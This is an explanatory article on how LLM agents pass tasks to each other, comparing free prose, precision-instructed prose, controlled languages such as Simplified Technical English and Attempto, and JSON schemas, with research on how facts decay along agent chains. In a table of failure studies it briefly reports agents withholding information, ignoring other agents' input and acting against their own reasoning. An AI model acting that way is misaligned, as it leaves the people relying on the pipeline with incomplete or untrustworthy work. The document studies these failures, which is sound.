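# Free or restricted language for communication between AI agents

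## What free and restricted messages are and how they are misunderstood

When AI agents that run on large language models (programs trained on text to write text) work on a task together, they usually exchange messages in ordinary prose. Prose can express anything, but readers can misread it. To make this less likely, designers can restrict the messages by limiting the vocabulary, prescribing whole phrases, requiring a label stating each message's purpose, putting the content in fixed fields, or making the receiver repeat the message back. Most of these restrictions are older than language models. Aircraft mechanics, air traffic controllers and the researchers who built software agents around 2000 all had reasons to want messages that could be understood in only one way.

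### Agents and handoffs

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop." The model gets a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a program that runs code, reads the result, and picks the next call, until it stops. At every step it works from what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once. A fact typed into one session does not stay in the model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the expert systems of the 1980s, where an operator could add a fact to a knowledge base and every later query would draw on it. Two agents can therefore run on the same model but have different information about the job, and one gets what the other has found only if something passes it on.

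Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* lists three situations in which several agents work better than one: irrelevant text crowds the context, parts of the job can run in parallel, or the job needs specialists with different tools or instructions. In one of its examples, a customer-support agent that looks up an order adds more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of order history to its context. If a separate agent does the lookup, the support agent receives a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. On an internal research test at Anthropic, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than the same model alone. But Anthropic estimates that teams use three to ten times as many tokens for equivalent tasks, and *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark paper on how well agents track what other agents know, concludes from earlier comparisons that the simpler system generally performs better when both have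 the same budget. Some of the extra tokens go to communication between the agents. When Anthropic split software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

A handoff is a message that passes a task from one agent to another, along with what the receiver needs to do it. Anthropic recommends that it contain an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. With some software, the sender doesn't have to choose what to include. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, for example, the next agent sees the entire earlier conversation by default, and a developer who wants to pass on less has to add a filter. This leaves little out, but it brings back the clutter that separate contexts are meant to avoid, and keeping the contexts clean requires a sender that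 can summarize.

### One sentence and its readings

Suppose a planning agent sends the following sentence to a scheduling agent, which assigns work to two engineers, Ana and Ben:

> Ana should check the migration with Ben before Friday and roll it back if it fails.

The migration moves a firm's customer records to a new database, and rolling it back means returning to the old one. The intended plan is for Ana to verify the move by Thursday night, with Ben's help, and to undo it if any records are missing, but the sentence's wording leaves most of this open.

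Some misunderstandings come from single words, as in "Ana should check the migration". Dictionary.com's entry for *check* includes both "to investigate or verify as to correctness" and "to stop or arrest the motion of". A scheduler that picked the second meaning would have Ana halt the migration, though context makes that unlikely. "Should" is harder to interpret, because the sentence can mean that Ana has to do the check or that the planner expects she will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) discusses a similar example, "John ought to be at home by now", which can express a duty or a conclusion from what the speaker knows. Most semanticists now treat such cases as one meaning that shifts with context rather than as true ambiguity, but the scheduler still has to choose a reading.

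The grammar is also ambiguous. "With Ben" can go with the checking, so that Ana and Ben do it together, or with the migration, so that Ana checks the one Ben is handling. English speakers also use "check with Ben" to mean "ask Ben". "Before Friday" clearly covers the check, but it is unclear whether it also covers the rollback.

The word "it" occurs twice and may refer to two different things. The thing Ana rolls back must be the migration, but the thing that fails could be the migration or the check. Suppose the copying program finishes without an error message, but 400 customers are missing from the new database. The check has failed, but the migration job has not. Ana will restore the old database if she thinks "it fails" refers to the check, but will leave the damaged one in use if she thinks it refers to the migration.

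Finally, the wording of the sentence does not settle its purpose. Many sentences can be used in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You want to cook dinner", which can be a statement or a request. The planner's sentence could be an order to book Ana's time, advice to weigh against her other work, or a report of something already arranged, in which case the scheduler has nothing to do.

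Three roles for Ben, two things that might fail and three purposes already make eighteen combinations. Readers discard most of them without noticing. Nobody who hears that someone is in a car accident every ten seconds, another of the encyclopedia's examples, thinks it is the same person each time. Ambiguity is dangerous when two readings are both plausible, as with the failed check, because a receiver that has found one sensible reading has no obvious reason to ask about another.

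The message also leaves out which Friday, which migration and how many missing records count as failure. These omissions are underspecification, which the encyclopedia distinguishes from ambiguity. An underspecified sentence has a clear meaning but lacks a detail. For example, "I am going to visit one of my sisters" has one meaning but leaves open which sister. A grammar rule can remove an ambiguity, but it cannot supply a date that the sender left out.

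### The same handoff in four forms

Free language is flexible, and two agents can use it without agreeing on anything beforehand. The advantages of restricted language are that a program can check each message and that, ideally, each message has only one reading. Bădică and colleagues write that natural language gives agents unprecedented flexibility but brings back the misreadings that the formal languages of older agent systems were meant to prevent.

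The planner's sentence, as written, is free natural language, which is prose with no rules on wording, order or layout. Of the four forms, it fixes the least about a message and excludes nothing. The planner could add that Ben distrusts the backup, or that a rollback would be a last resort, and the scheduler would have a fair chance of using that information.

Precision-instructed language is still ordinary prose, but the agent writes it under an instruction. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, an experiment on chains of agents, told the model to convey every fact and to keep numbers, names and codes word for word. Under such an instruction the planner might write:

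> Ana must verify migration M-7 by the end of Thursday, 10 December 2026. Ben must help Ana. The verification fails if any customer record is missing from the new database. If the verification fails, Ana must roll back M-7.

Ben's role, the deadline and the test for failure are now explicit, and "it" is gone. One ambiguity remains, because the scheduler still cannot tell whether to arrange all this or only note it. The writer can express anything English can, but in more words. This form doesn't guarantee clarity. An agent could follow the instruction to the letter by copying "with Ben" exactly and leave the next agent with the same ambiguity, and no simple program can check whether a paragraph has a second meaning.

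A controlled natural language sets deliberate limits on words, grammar or meanings. The following version borrows from two of them, Simplified Technical English, which aerospace firms use for manuals, and Attempto Controlled English, which computers can translate into logic:

> Ana must do a check of M-7 with Ben before Friday. If Ana finds an error, Ana must roll back M-7.

Simplified Technical English has a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each with one meaning and one part of speech, according to *About ASD-STE100*, a page by STEMG, the group that maintains the language. The checking program in Unwalla (2014), *Developing a term checker*, warns when "check" is used as a verb, so a writer would use "do a check" instead. The copy of the dictionary at Valar Atomics replaces the verb "should" with "must". Under Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules*, a phrase like "with Ben" modifies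 the verb, so it describes the checking and not the migration. It is still unclear whether Ben helps with the check or only watches, and which Friday is meant.

This form has lost something too, because without "should" a writer can't give mild advice in one word. Replacing it with "must" without thinking turns a recommendation into an order. The message also has a single reading only if the receiver applies the rules. Attempto warns that the same sentence can have many meanings when read as full English, and a language model will read it that way unless someone instructs it otherwise.

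In the last form the message is a schema, a fixed list of named fields, and it opens with a performative, a label for what the message does. The idea of the label predates language models. FIPA, a standards body for software agents, listed the performative among the elements of a message along with the sender, the receiver and the content, and its sample message of the type "request" FIPA filled with an instruction to open a file. In JSON, a common data format, the planner's handoff could look like this:

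```
{
  "performative": "request",
  "sender": "planner",
  "receiver": "scheduler",
  "task": "verify",
  "object": "M-7",
  "responsible": "Ana",
  "helper": "Ben",
  "deadline": "2026-12-10T23:59Z",
  "fails_if": "missing_records > 0",
  "on_failure": "roll_back"
}
```

The purpose is now explicit, and Ben's role is no longer ambiguous because the planner had to put his name in a particular field. A program can reject the message if the deadline is missing. But the message has no field for Ben's distrust of the backup. The designer could add a field for remarks, but whatever the planner wrote there would be free prose again, which can be read in more than one way.

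### Five ways for a handoff to fail

Besides ambiguity, a handoff can go wrong through omission, distortion in copying, missing shared context, or a wrong fact that every agent copies accurately. These problems need different fixes, so evidence that a format "reduces errors" is hard to use without knowing which errors.

Suppose the plan also forbids any rollback while the payroll program is running. The schema above has no field for a prohibition, so the planner leaves it out (an omission), and the scheduler receives a message that is valid and unambiguous but dangerous. Zeng measured such losses by having agents rewrite briefs six times in a set format. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as an owner, a deadline and a port number. When the agent was a small model (1.5 billion parameters), a strong model could recover 96% of the facts from the first rewrite in prose written under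 instructions to be precise, but only 80% from the first rewrite in a JSON schema. Garbled facts counted as lost along with missing ones, but both kinds of loss occurred when the agent converted the brief into the format (encoding loss).

Distortion in copying happens later, when an agent receives a fact intact but changes it when passing it on. For example, "before Friday" becomes "by Friday", then "on Friday". In Zeng's chains, the formats ranked in nearly the reverse order for this failure. Over the five further rewrites, the schema lost about 5 percentage points, precision-instructed prose about 15, and free prose about 22. The schema therefore made the earlier failure worse but this one much milder. When a strong model did the copying, the choice of format hardly mattered, since messages in every format still had at least 97% of the facts at the end.

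Restrictions on wording help least when agents lack shared context. Early versions of Anthropic's research system let the lead agent give subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. No word in that instruction is ambiguous enough to cause trouble, and a controlled language could allow it unchanged. The subagents were not told which period the lead agent meant or what the other subagents were doing. A schema with a required field for the period would have helped, but only if its designer had foreseen the need for one.

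*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports results from Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of failures came from specification and system design, such as unclear roles, and about 37% from misalignment between agents. Misalignment includes conflicting assumptions and incomplete context as well as breakdowns in the flow of information. *ToMAS* describes it as a failure to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. The 37% is therefore not the share of failures that clearer wording could prevent.

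A wrong fact gets through in all four forms. If the planner writes M-6 where the plan has M-7, the receiver gets M-6. Zeng tested this by swapping the owner's name in the small model's messages after the third rewrite, in one case "Felix Okafor" for "Hassan Petrov". Three rewrites later, the false name was still there in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and in 97% of those that used the schema. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no agent could have corrected the error from the message alone. Even when agents can compare messages, they often fail to do so. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates in which groups of agents saw each other's answers and still ended up wrong. They found failures to recover from or correct an error in 94.9% of them. Errors were nearly as common in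 debates that ended well, with at least one in 91.2% of a sample of 500, but the agents in those debates recovered from them far more often.

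## How errors build up as agents pass information on

Even if each handoff between agents loses very little, a long chain of them can lose a lot. A hop is one step in which an agent receives a message and writes the next one. If a fact that reaches an agent intact has probability $p$ of leaving intact, whatever happened at earlier hops, then it survives $n$ hops with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.98$, that is 89% after 6 hops and 67% after 20.

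A brief with twelve facts, the number Zeng used, would keep an average of 10.6 after 6 hops and 8 after 20. If facts are lost independently, the chance of keeping all twelve is 23% after 6 hops and less than 1% after 20. For a background report, the average is probably what matters. Losing a single fact can do more harm in the migration handoff, because the scheduler needs the person, the deadline and the rollback condition all at once.

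A success rate near 0.98 per briefing is plausible. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates this rate from about 1,000 recorded runs of five multi-agent frameworks. If each briefing independently goes wrong with probability $q$, a run with $h$ briefings contains at least one bad one with probability $1-(1-q)^h$, and the paper solves this for $q$. The resulting success rate per briefing is 0.977 if only derailed tasks and ignored messages count as failures, and 0.944 under a wider definition. Over 20 briefings, 63% or 32% of runs would have no failure, so the result depends heavily on how failure is defined, and also on the assumption that briefings fail independently.

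### Why independence may fail

When some facts are easier to keep than others, the formula underestimates how many survive. If half the facts in a brief are never lost and the other half survive each hop with probability 0.96, the average is still 0.98, but 72% of the facts remain after 20 hops instead of 67%, and 51% remain after 100 hops instead of 13%. This happens because the facts that are easily lost disappear early, and most of those left are the ones that are never lost. The formula never overestimates survival for any mixture of facts, since the average of $p^n$ over the facts is never smaller than the average $p$ raised to the power $n$.

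It is too optimistic when one loss causes another. If an agent drops the code M-7, the next one can't tell which migration "400 missing records" refers to, and may attach it to the wrong one. Agents that run on the same model are also poor checks on each other. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that an earlier theory of agent networks, which treats every failure as a missing message, leaves out confidently wrong messages and failures that agents share because of common training data.

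The formula also assumes that agents never recover a lost fact. This holds if each agent sees only the previous message, but an agent that can consult the original can recover the fact.

### Chains that copy

Zeng points out that earlier experiments on chains kept the message format fixed. They therefore measure how a chain changes a message, but can't show what difference a restriction would have made. The experiments differ most in the task they give the agents. Some use copying chains, where every agent has to pass on the content it received, while others use transforming chains, where agents have to select, summarize, analyse or recast the content, which requires some loss.

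Translation is close to pure copying, since a translator should change only the language. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections. They scored each version by splitting it into single claims and having a stronger model check each claim against the original.

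Llama repeatedly translated one news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 10 rounds, a bus was fined $50,000. After 50, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 the compensation went to a small car. The number 50,000 stayed in the text throughout, so a check for the number alone would have missed that its meaning had changed from the car's value to a fine and then to compensation.

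*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a similar loss in handoffs between agents, where information can remain available but no longer direct what the next agent does. For example, "Ana must roll back M-7 if records are missing" could turn into "the team has considered a rollback", which still mentions the rollback but no longer requires it.

The translation chains lost facts at different rates depending on the language. On the news texts, Llama lost facts about 4.5 times as fast with Thai as with French, and Mistral about 5.4 times as fast, though the margins of error are wide. Mohamed and colleagues' averages are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't be losses per round over the whole chain, because the worst, 0.04 for Mistral with Thai, would use up the entire score in 25 rounds. Combining the two models in one chain didn't help with French. With Thai, the mixed chain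 did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

A more restrictive prompt and control of the temperature (how randomly a model chooses words) reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Both models are also small and date from before 2025. A strong model told to convey every fact does far better. In Zeng's chains, at least 97% of the facts remained after six rewrites, or about 99.5% per hop. If that rate held, a chain would lose about a tenth of its facts over 20 hops.

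### Chains that select or transform

An agent that writes a handoff is seldom told to copy everything. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told each agent to share "the important parts" of a text with the next one. They tracked 26 details, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges, in an invented 195-word news story about a city that plans to renovate three libraries. In each of 100 chains, Gemini 3.0 Flash relayed the story 100 times, with no memory beyond the message. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details reached the end. A final agent told to write for a human reader recovered none of the lost details.

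Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, after which the text settled at about nine details. A fixed $p$ can't produce this curve, because falling from 26 details to 9 in 20 hops takes a $p$ of about 0.95, which would leave almost nothing after another 80 hops. Some facts were evidently easier to keep than others. Names, the place and the budget tended to last, while votes, percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly. This is a problem for agents at work, since a message like "Ben suspects that the backup is incomplete" consists of little more than an attribution and a hedge.

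In further studies with the same instruction, texts that began with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence, and weaker but valid arguments disappeared when they appeared alongside strong ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave people either the original texts or the versions from the end of the chains. The readers found the relayed versions more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them and had a weaker sense of the balance between views. An agent might be more suspicious than these human readers, but it would be just as unable to recover the lost evidence from the message.

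Some chains also change the kind of text. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists "semantic drift in sequential handoffs" among fifteen risks, and its example is a chain that turns a report into an advertisement. The paper attributes the drift to the structure of the system, in which later agents see only what earlier agents wrote, rather than to any agent's incentives. But someone who asks for an advertisement is also asking for the report's caveats to be removed, so a change counts as an error only if it goes beyond what the task called for, such as adding a feature that the report never mentioned.

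Accuracy fell most steeply in a chain of agents with unusual instructions. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested the model gpt-4.1-mini on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. A single agent picked the right one of four answers in 90.7% of runs. Accuracy was 41.2% with a chain of two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. These figures are from the March 2026 version of the paper.

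In the three-agent chain, only the first agent saw the question. It had to write two or three paragraphs analysing what the question asked and which fields of knowledge were relevant, without answering it. The second agent used that analysis to reason through the choices, and the third picked an answer. The first agent could follow its instructions exactly and still leave out the four options, in which case the others could only guess. The fall from 90.7% to 22.5% is therefore evidence of a poor division of labour, and shows little about how well agents copy information.

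Most of the loss came at the first handoff, when the question was turned into an analysis, rather than compounding with each handoff. That first handoff removed three quarters of the model's lead over guessing, cutting it from 66 percentage points to 16. If the second had removed the same share, three agents would have scored about 29%, well below the 43.5% they got. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) observes that much of the research on what summaries drop also covers only this first step, because the content it studies is compressed only once.

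Ao and colleagues also tried a three-agent chain in which the message consisted of four numbers, the first agent's probabilities for the answers A to D. This chain was right in 75.2% of runs, more often than the prose version. The numeric format may not explain the difference, because the content changed too. The four probabilities amount to an answer, which the first agent was not allowed to give in the prose version.

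### What a chain can and cannot recover

Ao and colleagues prove a more general result about chains that needs no independence. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $M_0$ the original evidence, and $M_1$ to $M_L$ the messages, where each agent writes its message from the previous one alone. An ideal reader of the evidence gives the right answer some probability, and an ideal reader of the last message usually gives it less. The average drop in the logarithm of that probability is

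$$I(Y; M_0 \mid M_1) + I(Y; M_1 \mid M_2) + \dots + I(Y; M_{L-1} \mid M_L)$$

Each term is the information about the answer that one message contains and the next one lacks. No term can be negative, so later agents can't recover what an earlier hop lost. Any term can be zero, though, which means that hop loses none of this information. A long chain that keeps what the decision depends on can therefore do better than a short one that loses it, so the number of hops is a poor predictor of which chain will fail.

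Correcting these errors takes information from outside the chain. If an agent only rereads its message, the ideal reader's chances stay the same, but running a test or checking the original can improve them. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues gave a planner eight scheduling problems with short reports from specialists, and it solved five. A reviewer with the same reports also ended with five correct plans, while a reviewer that could ask for the full records got all eight right. Eight problems is a small sample, but the planner had already made the best possible use of the reports, so thinking about them further could not have raised its expected score.

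Errors can shrink along a chain if the agents can still see the original prompt. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, in which every agent saw the original prompt and all earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed a few correct claims along with the unsupported ones.

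### How far the instruction creates the loss

When an experimenter tells agents to share the important parts, they leave things out partly because of that instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, found that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that settled the outcome in advance. Studies of how information and misinformation spread did worse than average, with neutral prompts in only 34.6% of those that gave enough detail to judge.

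The audit also repeated five experiments under stricter rules. These included neutral prompts, agents that didn't recognize the experiment, and a lasting memory, so that agents took in a message before retelling it. Many earlier studies had agents paraphrase the message immediately. Some effects vanished or reversed, including the decay of messages in the telephone game.

This is a serious objection to using such chains as models of human rumour, the use the audit examines. It is weaker here because agents in a software pipeline do work under instructions, often without any memory of earlier jobs. If the prompt asks for the important parts, the omissions are real whatever caused them. But the rates don't carry over. The 34% that survived in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains was measured with a one-sentence instruction, one model and one news story, so it is not a general decay rate for messages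 between agents.

The contrast with the 97% in Zeng's strong-model chains suggests that the instruction matters a great deal, but the two experiments also differ in model, text and length. Mohamed and colleagues' test of more restrictive prompts is cleaner evidence because the task stayed the same. It also suggests that the instruction matters, though some distortion remained.

### How many failures come from language

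Laboratory chains can show that messages decay, but not how often this decay causes failures in practice. The figure of about 37% for misalignment between agents comes from the April 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). The later conference version lowers this to 32.3%, according to the blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations*. A breakdown in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) has the same total and probably comes from that version, although the paper presents it as its own result. The last column of the table is a judgment about each kind of failure, not part of the data.

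| Kind of misalignment | April 2025 (% of all failures) | Later figures (%) | Could clearer messages help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's actions contradict its reasoning | 13.98 | 13.2 | Hardly |
| An agent doesn't ask when something is unclear | 11.65 | 6.8 | Often |
| An agent wanders off the task | 7.15 | 7.4 | Sometimes |
| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.33 | 2.2 | Hardly |
| An agent withholds information | 1.66 | 0.8 | Yes, if the format demands the information |
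| An agent ignores another's input | 0.17 | 1.9 | Hardly |

The largest item has little to do with language between agents, because the contradiction arises within a single agent. Unasked questions and withheld information together make up 13.3% of all failures in the April figures and 7.6% in the later ones. The totals would rise to 20.5% and 15.0% if every case of wandering off the task also began with an unclear message, but that is unlikely. Clearer messages might therefore address between one in thirteen and one in five failures. Some failures outside the category could also belong here, because an agent that disobeys its task specification may have misread it.

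These shares are less precise than their decimals suggest. Pitre and colleagues allowed a failure to have several labels because causes often interact, and a percentage for a single cause hides that. *MAD*, the public dataset for the taxonomy, has 1,642 labeled runs, but its set for testing agreement between human annotators has only 19. *ToMAS* searched runs with the misalignment label for errors about another agent's state and ended up with 39 clean cases.

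More explicit wording may not always help. Huang and colleagues found that agents did well when their roles were very clear and also when they were very vague, because in the vague case they adapted. They did worst when their roles were partly described, because the partial description interfered with their adapting. A message format that specifies only part of what an agent needs to know could have the same effect, though Huang and colleagues varied the roles and not the message format.

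### Labels that only the sender knows

Agents also write messages that are exact but useless to the reader. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) collected 480 replies from eight current models that worked on research and business projects for a scripted client. A separate model judged each reply, given everything the client had seen but none of the agent's work. A reply failed if the client couldn't interpret it, if it was in the wrong language, or if it didn't answer the request. Overall, 54% of replies failed, and failure rates ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. On a test set of 300 replies, the judging model agreed with the majority of five human annotators 82% of the time.

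Of the 258 failed replies, 222 contained something the client had no way to interpret. More than 40% of the failures referred to material the client had never seen, and more than 40% used labels the agent had coined during its work. One reply compared a result with the known weakness of "R07", an identifier for a research paper that only the agent had looked up. Replies failed more often after long jobs, with 70% failing after three or more rounds of tool use and 48% after none.

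R07 refers to exactly one paper, just as M-7 refers to one migration, and agents following a rule to keep names and codes word for word would pass it on unchanged any number of times. But a reader without the list still wouldn't know which paper it meant. Jiang and colleagues found that telling the agent who would read its reply made no difference. Explicit requirements for the reply lowered the failure rate from 52% to 43%, and having a second model rewrite the replies to the same requirements lowered it to 36%.

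An agent may be better placed than the readers in that study, who represent users, because it can look up R07 if it shares the sender's files. If it has only the message, it is in the same position as the client and, judging by Cemri and colleagues' figures, may well carry on without asking.

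## Restricting words and grammar

Controlled natural languages address ambiguity in ordinary words and sentences, which a reader may know well but can take in more than one way. This differs from the problem with a label like R07, which has one meaning that the reader doesn't know. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2014) counts a language as a controlled natural language only if somebody designed it deliberately, it restricts one natural language, and speakers of that natural language can still largely understand it. The survey covers 100 such languages based on English, the oldest from 1930.

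Their designers have mainly wanted either text that people can read or translate more easily, or text that a program can turn into logic with exactly one meaning. Of the 45 languages in the survey that aim at comprehension, only three also aim at formal representation. People settle small ambiguities from context, so a language for people can tolerate a few, but a program must have a rule for every case. Simplified Technical English is designed for readers, and Attempto Controlled English for programs, though people have to write the Attempto sentences.

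### Kuhn's four scales

Kuhn puts each language into one of five classes on each of four scales. Precision is how far the text fixes the meaning without context. Expressiveness is the range of things a writer can state, and naturalness is how closely the text resembles ordinary language. Simplicity is, unusually, measured by the number of pages needed to describe the grammar and its meaning completely, leaving out the vocabulary. English and propositional logic are at opposite ends of every scale. Propositional logic is a minimal formal language that joins whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not".

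| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Simplified Technical English scores the same as English except in precision, where it is one step higher. Its sentences are considerably less ambiguous, but a program still can't interpret them reliably. Despite its name, it gets the lowest score for simplicity, because its rules only remove things from English, which nobody can describe completely. It gets the top score for expressiveness because writers can say anything in it, though not always as briefly, since they can't use some common words, such as "should".

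Attempto is three steps more precise than English and two steps less expressive. It can state facts, relations, negations and rules about everything of a certain kind, which is roughly the range of first-order logic. Single sentences look natural, but longer texts are clumsy and repetitive. Attempto fixes the logical structure of a sentence, but what follows from a sentence with "must" or a plural can depend on assumptions the language doesn't supply. For example, a program that reads "Ana must roll back M-7" can determine that the rollback is necessary, but not what should happen if Ana doesn't do it.

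Across the survey, more precise languages tend to be less expressive (a rank correlation of −0.66) and less natural (−0.67). Formalized-English is one exception to the first tendency. It is in the top class for precision and the second-highest for expressiveness, but phrases like "bird with chrc a good health" make it less natural. Kuhn warns against using the scales to rank languages, since the best compromise depends on the job. If agents only ever need to report an engineer, a task and a deadline, they lose little by using a language that can't express much else.

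### The rules of Simplified Technical English

In 1979, European airlines asked aircraft manufacturers for a shared form of English, because the manufacturers' manuals varied in style and many mechanics were not native speakers. Issue 9 of the resulting standard, Simplified Technical English, came out in January 2025 and has 53 writing rules. According to STEMG, the group that maintains the standard, Issue 9 also lists roughly 900 approved words and about 1,200 unapproved ones with suggested alternatives. The next issue is due in January 2028.

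Allowing each word only one meaning rules out some common uses. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASD, the industry association that owns the standard, explains that "fall" means to move down by gravity, not to decrease, and that "about" means "concerned with", not "approximately". The dictionary also picks one word from each set of synonyms, so writers use "start" instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate". TechScribe's *ASD Simplified Technical English* gives the example of "follow", which can mean "come after" but not "obey". Without this restriction, "the check must follow the rollback plan" in a handoff could mean that the check comes after the plan or conforms to it.

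Nine hundred words are too few to describe an aircraft, so writers can add the technical nouns and verbs of their own field. Without such additions, a small vocabulary can produce absurd descriptions. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) cites Rudolf Flesch's complaint that Basic English, with its 850 words, turned a bomber into "an air plane sending down hollow balls". A software firm could add "migration" and "database", but another rule would forbid it from using different technical nouns for the same thing. In a chain of agents, if one agent wrote "the migration", the next could not call it "the transfer", which a third might take for a separate job.

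*Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9*, the documentation for a checking program, summarizes the grammar rules. An instruction can have at most 20 words, and a descriptive sentence at most 25. Instructions are in the imperative, and each sentence gives only one unless two actions happen at the same time. If the reader has to know a condition first, it comes before the command. Writers can't string together more than three nouns or use complex verb forms, so "we have received the reports" becomes "we received the reports". They also have to avoid most words ending in "-ing", because these can be several parts of speech. For example, "Running programs can damage the records" can mean that programs that are running can cause damage, or that the act of running them can. Writers also can't leave out words to make a sentence shorter.

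The planner's sentence about Ana and Ben has 16 words, so it meets the length limit. It breaks other rules by using "check" as a verb, giving two actions and putting the condition last. Correcting these would still leave it unclear what "it" refers to and what Ben is supposed to do. Requiring the imperative might make the purpose of the message clearer, because a planner that had to start with a command to the scheduler would need to decide whether to ask for Ana's time to be booked or only for a note to be made.

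A program can enforce only part of the standard. The checker finds unapproved words and contractions, but it can't find omitted words or check whether a writer used an approved word in its approved meaning. ASD recommends that writers have an advanced command of English and know the equipment they describe. According to Kuhn, the machinery manufacturer Caterpillar gave up its controlled language in 1982 partly because it could not enforce the basic guidelines. A language model may apply 53 rules more consistently than a technical writer, but it can follow all of them and still choose the wrong meaning.

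### How Attempto forces one reading

Attempto deals with ambiguity in two ways. It bans some ambiguous constructions and gives each of the others a fixed interpretation. A writer who means something else has to rephrase the sentence. Take this example:

> Ana starts a program that copies a database and deletes a backup.

Most English readers would probably think that the program deletes the backup, though the grammar also allows the reading that Ana deletes it. Under Attempto's rules, the sentence means that Ana deletes it. To say that the program does, the writer has to repeat "that", as in "a program that copies a database and that deletes a backup".

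Pronouns have a fixed interpretation too. "It" refers to the most recent noun phrase that fits in gender and number and that the rules make available. In "Ana starts a migration and a check. If it fails then Ana restores a backup.", "it" is the check. If the writer changes the order to "a check and a migration", "it" becomes the migration, though English speakers rarely expect the order of two nouns to matter so much. In the earlier case where the copying program finishes normally but 400 customers are missing, Ana restores the backup under the first wording but leaves the damaged database in use under the second.

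Orders create another difficulty in Attempto, because later sentences can't refer back to a noun phrase introduced under "must". After "Ana must start a check", the next sentence can't refer to that check as "it". Names don't have this problem, which is one reason to write "M-7" every time.

Word order also determines how "every" and "a" combine. In English, "Every engineer uses a backup" and "A backup is used by every engineer" can both describe engineers who each have their own. Attempto translates them into different formulas, in which $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is":

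$$\forall x\,\big(\text{engineer}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{backup}(y) \wedge \text{uses}(x,y))\big)$$

$$\exists y\,\big(\text{backup}(y) \wedge \forall x\,(\text{engineer}(x) \rightarrow \text{uses}(x,y))\big)$$

The first formula allows each engineer to use a different backup, while the second requires all of them to use the same one. An editor who changes the passive sentence to the active one for style therefore also changes what it claims about the backups.

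In each of these cases the sentence is valid Attempto and reads like normal English, so the writer has no reason to suspect that the program interpreted it differently. One protection is a paraphrase that spells out the chosen reading in short sentences, such as "A program copies a database. Ana starts the program. Ana deletes a backup." A writer who compares this with the intended plan will see the mistake. But the comparison adds a step to every message, and a careless writer can skip it.

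*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a study of proofs written by language models, considers controlled English as a middle way between prose and logic and rejects it. It argues that any controlled natural language is in practice a formal language, and that it would cause the models more difficulty in this setting. The argument fits Attempto better than Simplified Technical English, whose rules leave much of the interpretation to the reader. The example of the deleted backup suggests one source of difficulty, which is that writers may rely on English habits when a language looks like English. If the sender follows Attempto's rules and the receiver reads the message as English, they may disagree about who deletes the backup without either seeing any ambiguity.

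### Experiments with mechanics and students

Simplified Technical English, then called Simplified English, was in use for almost a decade before researchers tested whether it helped readers. Critics complained that its rules rested on anecdote and intuition. Jahchan and colleagues review five studies from the 1990s that compared ordinary maintenance instructions with Simplified English versions. The first, by Shubert and colleagues (1995), measured how well readers understood the instructions, how easily they located information and how long they took. Simplified English helped overall, but the gain came from the longer, more difficult of two procedures. On the shorter, easier one, comprehension did not improve significantly, and readers of the simplified version took longer to respond.

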